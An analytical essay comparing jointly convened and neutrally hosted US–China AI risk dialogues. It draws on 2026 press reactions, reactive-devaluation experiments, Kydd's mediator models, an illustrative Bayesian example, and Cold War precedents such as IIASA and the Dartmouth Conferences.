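# Joint Chinese–Western Convening of AI Risk Dialogues Compared with Neutral Hosting

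## What is the suspicion, and what do the two designs change?

Chinese and Western scientists, scholars and officials meet regularly to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly its misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons and the loss of human control over it. Some of these meetings are private, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang have convened since 2023. The US and Chinese governments also set up an official US–China AI Dialogue in 2026, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. At the United Nations, each country has backed an AI resolution that the other proposed.

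All of these efforts face the containment suspicion, the belief among many Chinese officials and scholars that Western AI safety proposals serve to slow or limit China's technological rise. Two common ways of organising a dialogue aim to weaken it. In co-convening, Chinese and Western people or institutions jointly invite the participants, set the agenda and answer for the result. In neutral hosting, a third party that neither side controls, such as Singapore or a UN body, calls the meeting and sets or brokers its agenda. Both designs change who runs the dialogue but leave American policy on computer chips as it is, so much of their effect depends on whether the suspicion comes from who runs the dialogue or from the chip policy.

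### The suspicion as its holders state it

The sharpest recent statements date from September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow work on the most capable models. He also wanted the US government to stop China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to close two ways around such a ban, smuggling and the remote use of data centres in other countries (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

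The state-run newspaper Global Times replied the next day with an editorial, which Beijing Daily carried in Chinese as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Taking aim at China's AI". The editorial based its argument on the order of Amodei's steps, in which the United States would first choke off China's supplies to open up a gap, and only then offer conditional talks on slowing down together. It said the true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", in the English wording of The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A second Global Times article, carried by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), offered some evidence from Amodei himself, quoting his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

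Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, made a subtler argument in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026). He accepted that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the risk, but argued that Amodei also means to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. This is harder to answer than a charge of bad faith, because a safety measure can be sincere and still favour the side that proposes it.

Two months earlier, Hu Dingkun had made a similar case in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real supervillain of global AI?"), Hu (2026) wrote that the US government restricts the release of advanced models in the name of "safety" to create a technology gap and keep its advantage.

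In private the complaint is broader. The author of Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter piece from May 2026, has taken part in unofficial US–China meetings and describes several strands of Chinese expert opinion:

- The United States lacks even a basic federal AI law, so some ask why Americans keep presenting themselves as the leaders on AI safety.
- Some see a historical pattern in which the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large.
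- Others worry that joint testing of models could become a channel for gathering intelligence on Chinese firms.
- Many doubt that an American commitment would survive Congress or the next change of administration.

The facts behind these views are mostly public. According to Asia Times (2026), the US government has kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, out of China since 2019. It banned exports of high-end Nvidia processors in October 2022 and extended the lithography controls a year later. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the Chinese developer Zhipu AI to its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. In June 2026 the government extended controls to AI models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that it ordered Anthropic to restrict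 foreign access to two of its models, then later lifted the restriction on one and kept the stronger one for approved American users.

American leaders have also talked openly of dominance. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Donald Trump said in September. In May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced talks with China on AI guardrails and, in the same interview, called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese reader could reasonably link the talks to that goal.

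The suspicion is compatible with believing that AI is dangerous and with wanting to talk. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published a list of six principal AI risks on the weekend of Amodei's essay, even as Beijing rejected the calls to slow down. The Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's competitive position. Less than two weeks earlier, Xiao (2026) had set out a detailed programme for cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Chinese participants in a dialogue therefore need little convincing that the risks are real, but they do need to be convinced that a given proposal is not meant to hold China back.

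### The reply that safety and export controls are separate

The usual Western answer is that safety talks and export controls are different matters, which governments can and should handle separately. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, make this case most carefully. They want the official dialogue to be an exchange of technical practice, such as how to test a model before release, in which neither side adopts a safety measure in return for a concession from the other. Export controls would stay off the agenda. The separation would bind the Americans too, since they warn against using safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to press Chinese firms to stop releasing models openly. They expect that China would see such pressure as a backdoor way to restrain its competitiveness.

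American participants in the unofficial meetings also appeal to self-interest. They argue that a catastrophe that began in the United States would soon reach China, so cooperation is not a concession to anyone.

Some evidence suggests that the two policies can run side by side. In November 2026, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and an alleged Chinese spy made tighter chip controls likely. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) still expected the safety talks to go ahead. The same week, Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences while they set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

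But the reply addresses agendas, not the suspicion about motives. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty from Beijing's side: if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times, judges the talks partly by issues the separation would exclude, and expects no American compromise on those China truly cares about, including access to technology and looser export controls. Xiao is more moderate but does not accept a clean separation either, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

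Statements by former US officials also weaken the reply. Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, wants the talks to leave export controls aside, but he has also written that they should aim for safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with modest constraints on American capabilities. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that other former officials have defended the dialogue by saying it gives Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help sell the talks in Washington, but it also confirms what some of the Chinese experts already fear about joint testing.

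No choice of convener can address the part of the suspicion that rests on chip controls and on what American leaders say at home. The choice can address suspicion about who defines the dialogue. In remarks collected in AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May 2026 that China would not accept being folded into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A dialogue that Chinese participants helped to define at least meets that objection.

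### Three tracks

How much authorship matters depends partly on who is talking. Diplomats sort dialogues into tracks. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks, such as IDAIS, include only private experts. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts.

Track 1 officials can commit their governments, but they speak from instructions and may know little about the technology. Private experts on Track 2 can think aloud and change their minds, but nobody has to act on their conclusions. Xiao describes this as an "expertise-authority gap" between the companies and universities that hold most of the knowledge about frontier risks and the state, which has the power to make policy. Track 1.5 is meant to bring officials and experts together, though participants speak somewhat less candidly. Joint convening and neutral hosting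 can each be used on any track. Two governments or two professors can co-convene, and a neutral host can invite ministers or scientists.

### Six functions of convening

Convening involves at least six tasks: inviting the participants, setting the agenda, chairing the sessions, paying the costs, staffing the secretariat, and approving the final text. The secretariat is the staff who draft the agenda, manage invitations and money, and prepare the text between meetings. The table shows each arrangement in its pure form.

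| Function | Single-sided host | Co-convening | Neutral hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting | Host | Both sides together, or each for its own delegation | Third party |
| Setting the agenda | Host | Both sides, by agreement | Third party sets or brokers it |
| Chairing | Host | Co-chairs from each side | Third party, or a chair it appoints |
| Paying | Host | Both sides, or donors acceptable to both | Third party, its members or its donors |
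| Staffing the secretariat | Host | Joint staff, or a team on each side | Third party |
| Approving the final text | Host, often as a chair's statement | Both sides, each with a veto | Participants, on a draft the third party brokers, or the third party alone |

Of a host's functions, outsiders notice inviting first. In November 2024 the US government gathered a new network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. Whatever the reasons, the meeting could not show Chinese officials that they had a share in the rules. When China hosts alone, the same problem arises in Washington, where some see the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, as a rival to an American-led grouping called Pax Silica.

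Real dialogues rarely match one column in every row, and sides that are formally equal can have unequal influence. The official US–China channel belongs to both governments, yet Xiao observed before its first round that Beijing had published no clear agenda of its own, which left the Americans to shape many of the proposed items. Funding and staffing can also give one side more influence. Two co-chairs may be listed as equals on the invitation while one side's foundation pays for the hotel and one side's staff write the first draft, which usually determines what participants argue about.

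Co-convening gives the Chinese side a veto and therefore a share of the responsibility, so a Chinese co-chair who approved the text cannot easily call it an American product. Neutral hosting takes the drafting away from the Americans without giving it to the Chinese. This gives China a weaker form of ownership but suits another of its concerns. According to Geopolitechs, some analysts fear that a two-power framework on AI would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries, and Cai likewise insists that AI governance must not become a closed club. A UN body can address that concern in a way that an American and a Chinese co-chair alone cannot.

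Where a dialogue meets is a separate choice from who owns it. The 2024 talks took place in Geneva, but they were not a case of neutral hosting because the Swiss did not set the agenda. A dialogue with joint owners can also meet in a third country for practical reasons. Xiao regards such meetings as essential because Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet, and some worry that taking part could make later travel or academic exchange harder. Meeting in a third country eases that problem.

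### Four observable signs

Outsiders can look for signs that the suspicion is fading in four places: who attends and at what rank, who signs, whether Chinese official texts take up the result, and how Chinese media describe it. These signs are more useful than a claim that a dialogue "built trust", which is close to untestable because nobody can inspect the private beliefs of Chinese officials.

Attendance at Geneva in 2024 was a poor sign. The Americans sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the Chinese government sent mainly political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. But rank alone can mislead. In mid-2026 there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's seven-man top committee, to the new dialogue. His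 attendance would have shown that the leadership took the talks seriously, but it would not have added anyone who could discuss how to test a model.

Signing a statement is riskier than attending a meeting, because the signer has to defend the text at home. The risk rises with seniority, so the serving head of a state institute risks more than a retired professor. The highest-level example is from 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's name was on the affirmation, although it was not a formal agreement and neither side's restraint depended on the other's.

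Uptake in official texts is probably the most informative sign and the easiest to misread. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, as evidence that managing AI risk is a global problem. This was uptake of foreign work, but in a think-tank essay, not a government document. In an official speech in Shanghai that July, Xi called for AI that is secure, controllable and always under human control, but China's own governance initiative of October 2023 had already used the language of safety and controllability. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence unless someone can trace a phrase or commitment back to a particular dialogue.

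Media coverage changes fastest. On September 13, 2026, the Global Times denounced Amodei's plan as a Cold War script. On September 21, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the first official round a plain headline and described the wider economic talks around it as candid and constructive. Days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation while warning the Americans against an "iron curtain" around it.

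The chip controls were still in place after that fortnight, so the tone must have changed for another reason. Joint ownership is one possibility. A more mundane one is that Xi had personally agreed to the official talks, and Chinese state media do not attack what he has agreed to.

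## Why does it matter who a proposal comes from?

Chinese state media wrote more calmly about the official talks than about Amodei's plan, but the two also differed in content, so origin alone may not explain the difference in tone. Psychologists isolate the effect of origin by showing people the same text attributed to different sources. They find that readers often like it less when the source is an adversary, a tendency they call reactive devaluation.

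### One text, several authors

Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, reviewed experiments that he and his Stanford colleague Constance Stillinger had begun in the 1980s. In one of them, interviewers stopped pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area and described the same plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, varying only who had supposedly proposed it. Among people told that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 percent of those told it came from an unnamed group of policy analysts and 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

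The unnamed analysts are the closest thing in this research to a neutral host, and the result is encouraging for that design. Attributing the proposal to the analysts instead of Gorbachev closed 36 points of the 46-point gap between him and Reagan. However, the pedestrians had no reason to wonder who had hired the analysts, whereas a Chinese official who hears that Singapore drafted an agenda may well wonder who approached Singapore.

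The other early experiment took place at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Students compared two compromises. In the partial sale, the university would immediately sell only its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. In the deadline plan, it would set a deadline and sell all the shares later if apartheid had not begun to end. When students heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline plan, 85 percent called the partial sale the bigger concession. When they heard that it was about to adopt the partial sale, only 40 percent did. Among students who heard nothing about the university's intentions, 69 percent did.

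This result is a problem for both joint convening and neutral hosting. The university was the other party throughout, yet students still thought less of whichever plan they were about to get. Chinese experts might similarly see a joint testing agreement as generous while Washington resists it, and as rather thin once Washington agrees, no matter who chaired the meeting.

In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) applied the method to an ongoing conflict, using real negotiating texts. Israeli Jews who were told that a peace plan came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who were told that it came from their own government, which had in fact written it. Another of the studies used a Palestinian plan, and both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of it when it was attributed to the other side.

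That study also produced a finding that matters a good deal for joint convening. The Israeli government of the time was dovish, and Jewish "hawks" regarded a proposal under its name as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Jewish "doves" did not. A label from one's own country therefore helps only with readers who think that the author is really on their side. A Chinese co-convener whom hardliners in Beijing regard as too close to the Americans could have the same trouble as that government. (How much standing particular co-chairs have at home is a matter for a later section.)

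Maoz and colleagues also looked at how readers interpret a plan's terms, since a clause may seem to mean something different depending on who wrote it. AI safety proposals are often ambiguous enough for this to happen. "Joint testing" could mean that two institutes compare methods, or that foreigners get to examine a company's unreleased model. Chinese experts who already fear intelligence gathering will tend to assume the second meaning if they think an American drafted the clause.

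None of these experiments put both sides' names on one text, so the evidence for joint authorship is indirect. The own-government result suggests that a Chinese name would help with Chinese readers, but *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction to a Concession* suggests that the adversary's approval could hurt. In that experiment, Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had offered, together with a press report that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected it. They thought better of the concession when the Palestinians had rejected it. Readers of a joint statement learn that their own people helped to write it, which should raise their opinion of the text, and that the adversary is happy with it, which may lower their opinion. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for Chinese or American readers of an AI safety text.

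### Is the devaluation reasonable?

It can be sensible to value a proposal less because it comes from an adversary. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably treat an opponent's support as a clue. The study contrasts this with a "need for implementation". People who want an agreement to last have a reason to prefer terms the other side will keep, so the other side's approval can also count in a proposal's favour.

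Some devaluation seems to come from something other than an inference about motives, so better evidence about motives would not cure all of it. In *Affirming the Self to Promote Agreement with Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011), a professor offered participants a concession. Those who had first concentrated on a personal value that was important to them were less inclined to belittle the offer. The exercise gave them no information about the professor's intentions, and it did not work by making them think better of the professor. A second study repeated the result. Some devaluation would therefore probably survive even a perfectly designed dialogue.

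Researchers have long recommended neutral outsiders as a remedy. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, listed reactive devaluation among four barriers to agreement and suggested how a neutral third party might help with each. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, ran experiments on how reactive devaluation and other psychological effects can influence the settlement of lawsuits. But the parties may not see an outsider as neutral. A research plan in the grants database Grantome hypothesized that partisans tend to see hostile bias in mediators and other third parties, and proposed to study this tendency. If the hypothesis holds for AI dialogues, both Beijing and Washington could suspect the same host of bias.

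### When a partisan is more credible than a neutral

The experiments measure how people react to a name, which doesn't explain when a suspicious government should believe a go-between. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built two mathematical models of this problem, one about resolve and one about trust, with nearly opposite results.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, compared two warnings. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri dismissed the warning, which was true, replying, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told President Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously,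 and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Haig's warning was not credible because he favoured Britain and would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Milosevic could believe the Russians because they favoured Serbia and had no reason to frighten him for nothing.

In the resolve model, two players bargain over something divisible. Player 1 is content with the present division and makes an offer. Player 2 may prefer fighting to the present division, and only player 2 knows its own cost of fighting. A mediator receives an imperfect signal about whether that cost is high or low, then tells player 1 something that may be true or false. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk because it has no direct effect on payoffs and matters only if it changes what someone believes.

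Suppose the signal indicates that player 2 will not fight. If the mediator reports this honestly, player 1 offers less, and the chance of a fight rises because the signal may be wrong. A mediator who only wants peace will therefore claim that player 2 is ready to fight, whatever the signal. Player 1 can work this out, and so ignores the claim.

Kydd's illustrative numbers show how strong the mediator's temptation to lie is. Player 1 holds 60 percent of the prize, has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight, and thinks player 2 is equally likely to fight or not fight over the present division. The mediator's signal is right 60 percent of the time. Putting these values into Kydd's equations gives a 0.20 probability of conflict if the mediator honestly reports that player 2 is probably unwilling to fight, and about 0.03 if the mediator lies.

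The mediator will tell the truth in these conditions only if she wants player 1 to do well enough that she dislikes unnecessary concessions. If a fight does as much damage to her as to player 1, then with the same numbers she must care about player 1's share at least 0.78 times as much as player 1 does, but no more than about 1.38 times as much. Above that limit, she would urge player 1 to stand firm even when conceding would be in player 1's own interest.

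Kydd found some support for the model in earlier statistical work. Patrick Regan had found that neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. Christopher Gelpi, studying crises between 1918 and 1988, had found that a challenger did worse when it was allied to the mediator, as we would expect if mediators get concessions from their own allies. But Kydd acknowledged that many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which can threaten or reward an ally as well as inform it.

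Some evidence also counts against the model. Andrew Stigler disputes the Kosovo case, arguing that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's preferences by then and that the threat of invasion was unimportant. Robert Rauchhaus challenged the model more broadly by building a similar one in which neutral mediators can be credible. When he tested it on past disputes, in work published in 2006, impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones.

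Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Kydd calls a mediator unbiased if she does not care how the parties divide the prize. Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral if she prefers an outcome between the two settlements on offer, so his neutral mediator does care about the result. Both agree that a mediator who wants only peace is useless. A "neutral" host could therefore be a government with no view on AI policy or one with a definite view somewhere between those of Washington and Beijing.

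### When bias destroys trust

In the trust model from *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006), each side is unsure whether the other will keep its word. This is closer to the containment suspicion, because Beijing worries more that China might accept limits in good faith and the Americans might then use them to pull ahead than that Washington is tougher than it looks.

A draft, Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, sets out the mathematics. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who cooperates alone loses *a*, and a player who defects alone gains *b*. If *b* is more than 1, a player does better by cheating a partner who cooperates, and Kydd calls such players untrustworthy. Neither player knows the other's *b*. If *θ* is the chance that the other side will cooperate, a player should cooperate only when

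*b* ≤ 1 − *a*(1 − *θ*)/*θ*.

A player who would lose 1 by cooperating alone and gain just 0.5 by defecting alone would rather cooperate with a reliable partner than cheat it, but first needs to be at least two-thirds sure the partner will cooperate. Two such players can both defect even though neither wants to cheat. A mediator can help here by vouching for each player to the other, if they believe her.

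Two players will believe a mediator only if she has a reason to warn each of them when the other can't be trusted. In a single encounter, according to Kydd, she must prefer no deal to one in which either player cheats the other, a preference he calls exploitation aversion. A mediator who only wants cooperation has no reason not to vouch for everyone, so the players can't rely on what she says. A mediator biased towards player 1 can be honest with player 1 about player 2, since she does not want her own side cheated. But she would be glad to see player 2 cheated, so player 2 has no reason to trust her.

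The published version gives three conditions for a mediator who meets the parties only once. She has to care about the issue in dispute, prefer a moderate outcome, and not be too averse to conflict. The last condition matters because a mediator desperate to prevent conflict will say anything that might prevent it.

A mediator who leans somewhat to one side may still tell the truth if she expects to work with the parties again. If they would never rehire a mediator who vouched for a party that then cheated, she has a reputation to protect. The draft contrasts this with President Bill Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from a settlement and could not expect another chance of that size. UN mediators, or countries that specialise in mediation, such as the Scandinavian ones, have more to lose by misleading anyone.

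The main empirical problem for the trust model is that biased insiders seem to mediate well. Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston studied 364 mediation efforts since 1945 and found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to succeed more often. Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach found that parties to conflicts in Central America preferred mediators from within the community, even somewhat partial ones, to neutral outsiders. Kydd replies that these insiders have to go on living with everyone afterwards, and that his model allows some bias in such cases. That is a fair reply for Central America, but the bloc result is harder to interpret because disputes inside a bloc may be easier to settle. It also offers little guidance for the United States and China, which share no bloc.

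### A Chinese co-convener and a neutral host

A convener often has to vouch for people as well as carry messages. People in Beijing and Washington will ask the co-convener from their own country whether the other side is serious.

In both of Kydd's models, a Chinese co-convener who is loyal to Chinese interests can credibly tell Beijing when an American proposal is sincere, because that person does not want China cheated or talked into needless concessions. The same person would have little credibility in Washington, and the reverse is true of a Western co-convener. Kydd's models contain only one mediator, so pairing two goes beyond what he proved, but his reasoning supports it because each co-convener reassures their own side and neither has to persuade the other's government.

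This works only if the co-convener knows something that Beijing does not. Kydd points out that a go-between who only relays the other side's claims doesn't help, because a party that would bluff its opponent will also bluff the go-between. Years of meetings could help a Chinese scientist judge independently which American colleagues mean what they say, but they could also change the scientist's sympathies. Haig judged British resolve correctly because he had long dealt with British officials, and the same history made Argentina discount his word. The contact that teaches a co-convener about the Americans may likewise make Beijing less willing to believe what the co-convener reports.

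A neutral host's credibility depends on its stake in the outcome. A government that wants a successful summit but does not care what the summit decides has every reason to assure each side of the other's good faith, so neither side should give those assurances much weight. A host that would suffer if either power gained a decisive advantage in AI is more credible, because it would not want either China or the United States to be cheated. Singapore could plausibly claim to be such a host. So could a UN body answerable to many countries, although its staff may also have careers that depend on producing an agreement.

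Repetition favours hosts that run a dialogue every year over those that hold one summit. The press in the host's country may also help. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on the resolve model and argue that democratic mediators face greater political consequences for deception, because journalists in a democracy are more likely to uncover it. That could make even a neutral mediator believable, if Beijing also thinks foreign journalists would uncover a deception.

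In Kydd's trust model, mediators who see conflict as extremely harmful are tempted to vouch for everybody. This is uncomfortable for the whole field, because some people organise AI risk dialogues out of a belief that failure could end in human extinction. A reputation at home can restrain a Chinese co-convener, who would have to explain to colleagues in Beijing why an arrangement he or she had recommended turned out to favour the Americans. A neutral host may never have to give such an explanation.

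### A worked example

The go-between has only talked so far, but accepting a design can also be informative if it means giving something up. Kydd contrasts cheap talk with costly signals, such as mobilising troops in a crisis, which people believe because they are hard to fake. A Western sponsor that gives a Chinese partner a real veto gives up control of the agenda. A sponsor that wanted to use the dialogue for containment would mind that loss much more than a sincere one.

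The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. A Chinese official thinks that there is a 0.5 probability that the agenda serves containment. A sincere sponsor would accept any of the designs with probability 0.9. A containing sponsor would accept a design with probability *c*, which depends on how much control it expects to lose. By Bayes' rule, once the official sees the sponsor accept, the probability of containment becomes

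0.5*c* / (0.5*c* + 0.5 × 0.9), which simplifies to *c* / (*c* + 0.9).

A real joint veto would let the Chinese side strike out any item designed to hold China back. If a containing sponsor would accept such a veto with probability 0.3, the official's suspicion falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the sponsor instead proposes a neutral host that it expects to steer, perhaps through funding or friendly officials, and a containing sponsor would accept that with probability 0.8, suspicion falls only to about 0.47. A Chinese co-chair with a place on the platform but no veto reduces suspicion slightly less, to about 0.49, if a containing sponsor would accept one with probability 0.85.

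The ranking reverses if the host is truly independent and the joint veto is weak. Suppose the neutral host alone sets the agenda and takes no money from either side, so that a containing sponsor would accept with probability only 0.2. Suppose also that, under joint convening, the Chinese co-chair can refuse to sign the final text, but the Western side pays for the meeting and its staff write every draft. A containing sponsor might accept that arrangement with probability 0.7. Suspicion then falls to 0.18 under the neutral host, but only to 0.44 under the joint veto.

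| Design | Chance that a containing sponsor accepts | Official's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Joint convening, real veto | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neutral host that the sponsor expects to steer | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Chinese co-chair without a veto | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Neutral host that controls the agenda | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Joint convening, weak veto | 0.70 | 0.44 |

In every row, the deciding factor is how much the design would hurt a sponsor with bad intentions. A refusal is informative for the same reason. If the sponsor turns down a real joint veto, the official's suspicion rises to about 0.88, because a sponsor seeking containment refuses seven times as often as a sincere one. A Chinese institution could therefore learn about a sponsor's intentions by asking for a veto, even if it doesn't expect to get one.

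An official who initially puts the chance of containment at 0.8 still puts it at 0.57 after the sponsor accepts a real veto. The example also assumes that the official knows what kind of veto it is, but outsiders often cannot tell this from an invitation with two names on it. If the official in the example thinks the co-chair is equally likely to have a real veto or none at all, suspicion falls only to about 0.39. The Chinese side could get some of the remaining benefit by using its veto where officials can see it, for instance by striking an item from a draft agenda that Beijing has already read.

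## What did earlier bodies run jointly by rivals show?

The vetoes in that example are invented, but rivals have jointly run real bodies and bargained hard over who would control them. Three of the best known date from the Cold War: a research institute near Vienna, the Dartmouth Conferences of prominent citizens, and the Pugwash conferences of scientists. More recently, starting in 2021, the US Treasury and China's central bank co-chaired a working group of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies.

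### A research institute with two owners

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that American and Soviet scientists work together on problems that troubled all advanced societies, such as energy, health and the oceans. In 1972, scientific organisations from twelve countries in both blocs signed the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), as IIASA's *Science Diplomacy* recounts. Howard Raiffa, who helped negotiate the charter and became IIASA's first director, described the bargaining in a 1992 talk.

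McGeorge Bundy, for the Americans, and Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official, agreed on the main terms during a walk in the woods at a 1969 meeting in Moscow. The director would be an American and the chairman of the governing council a Soviet. Gvishiani himself suggested English as the working language. Each superpower would pay a third of the budget, starting at $2 million a year, and the other members would pay the rest. The Americans had not expected the Soviets to match their money, let alone in convertible currency.

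Hiring was harder to settle. The Western members insisted that the directorate approve every scientist a country sent, and Gvishiani liked the idea but faced constraints at home. After about six months of argument, they agreed that Moscow would submit long lists of names, the institute would choose from them, and Moscow would add more names if nobody on a list was suitable.

The council decided by majority vote except on key issues, where the Soviets had something close to a veto. Raiffa could remember only one real vote, on where to put the institute. On everything else, members talked until they agreed on the wording. Soviet objections therefore shaped a good deal before any vote, without the Soviets having to use their veto in public. When they objected to "advanced industrialized societies" in the proposed name, and then to "common problems", Raiffa suggested "applied systems analysis",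 partly because nobody would know what it meant.

The members also avoided subjects that might embarrass one of them. Gvishiani warned that population would cause trouble in Moscow as "a capitalist problem", so the institute left it out. Three years later, a Soviet review criticised the programme for omitting it. The council rejected a plan to help negotiators on the law of the sea because it was too political. The remaining programme consisted of useful technical work on energy, ecology and water. In the 1980s the institute's researchers also built a computer model of acid rain, which European governments later used when negotiating cuts in sulphur emissions.

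Austria provided IIASA with a dilapidated palace at Laxenburg but, like Switzerland in 2024, did not set the agenda. The founders had planned to put the institute in Britain until the British expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. In Vienna, Raiffa got a cool reception from the head of the UN's industrial development agency, who cared about relations between North and South, while IIASA dealt with East and West. Some Chinese analysts now have the same reservation about a two-power framework for AI.

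Parity was awkward in practice. At first, Raiffa's cheques needed the signature of his Soviet deputy in Moscow, and getting a cheque for $50 could take three weeks. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, gave Raiffa a discretionary fund of $300,000, and he spent from it and asked for the council's approval afterwards. The council seems not to have minded, but a formally equal arrangement had come to depend partly on American money that the American director controlled.

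The bargain failed over money. Raiffa thought it a "terrible error" to have assumed that the American contribution would be easy to increase, since the people who created the institute lost power and it was very hard to get anyone else to raise the funds. In 1982 the Reagan administration stopped government funding, and the National Academy of Sciences gave up the American membership, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over with private money. Gvishiani, a Soviet official, stayed on as chairman until 1987, according to SourceWatch's *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis*, so he led the institute for several years without American government support.

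### Conversations without a communiqué

The Dartmouth Conferences required less of their participants. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, proposed them to the Soviet Peace Committee in Moscow in May 1959 with President Dwight Eisenhower's approval, according to *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*. The first conference met in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and the second met in Crimea the next year. Later conferences also took place in one country or the other.

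Each side brought its own delegates. Cousins and the Russia scholar Philip Mosely formed a small group that chose the Americans, and the Ford Foundation paid for the first meeting and for the Americans' travel to the second. The American planning committee listed in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (1960) included a Ford Foundation official. The Kettering Foundation, another American charity, later became the sponsor and administered the conferences. By 1984 the meetings had co-chairs, but the Americans outnumbered the Soviets 18 to 12.

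Participants in these meetings met in closed sessions and issued no joint text or public statement. The Kettering Foundation published the substance of the discussions some time later. Without a joint text, Soviet participants avoided the risk of signing anything, but the meetings also lacked the most visible sign that the two sides had agreed.

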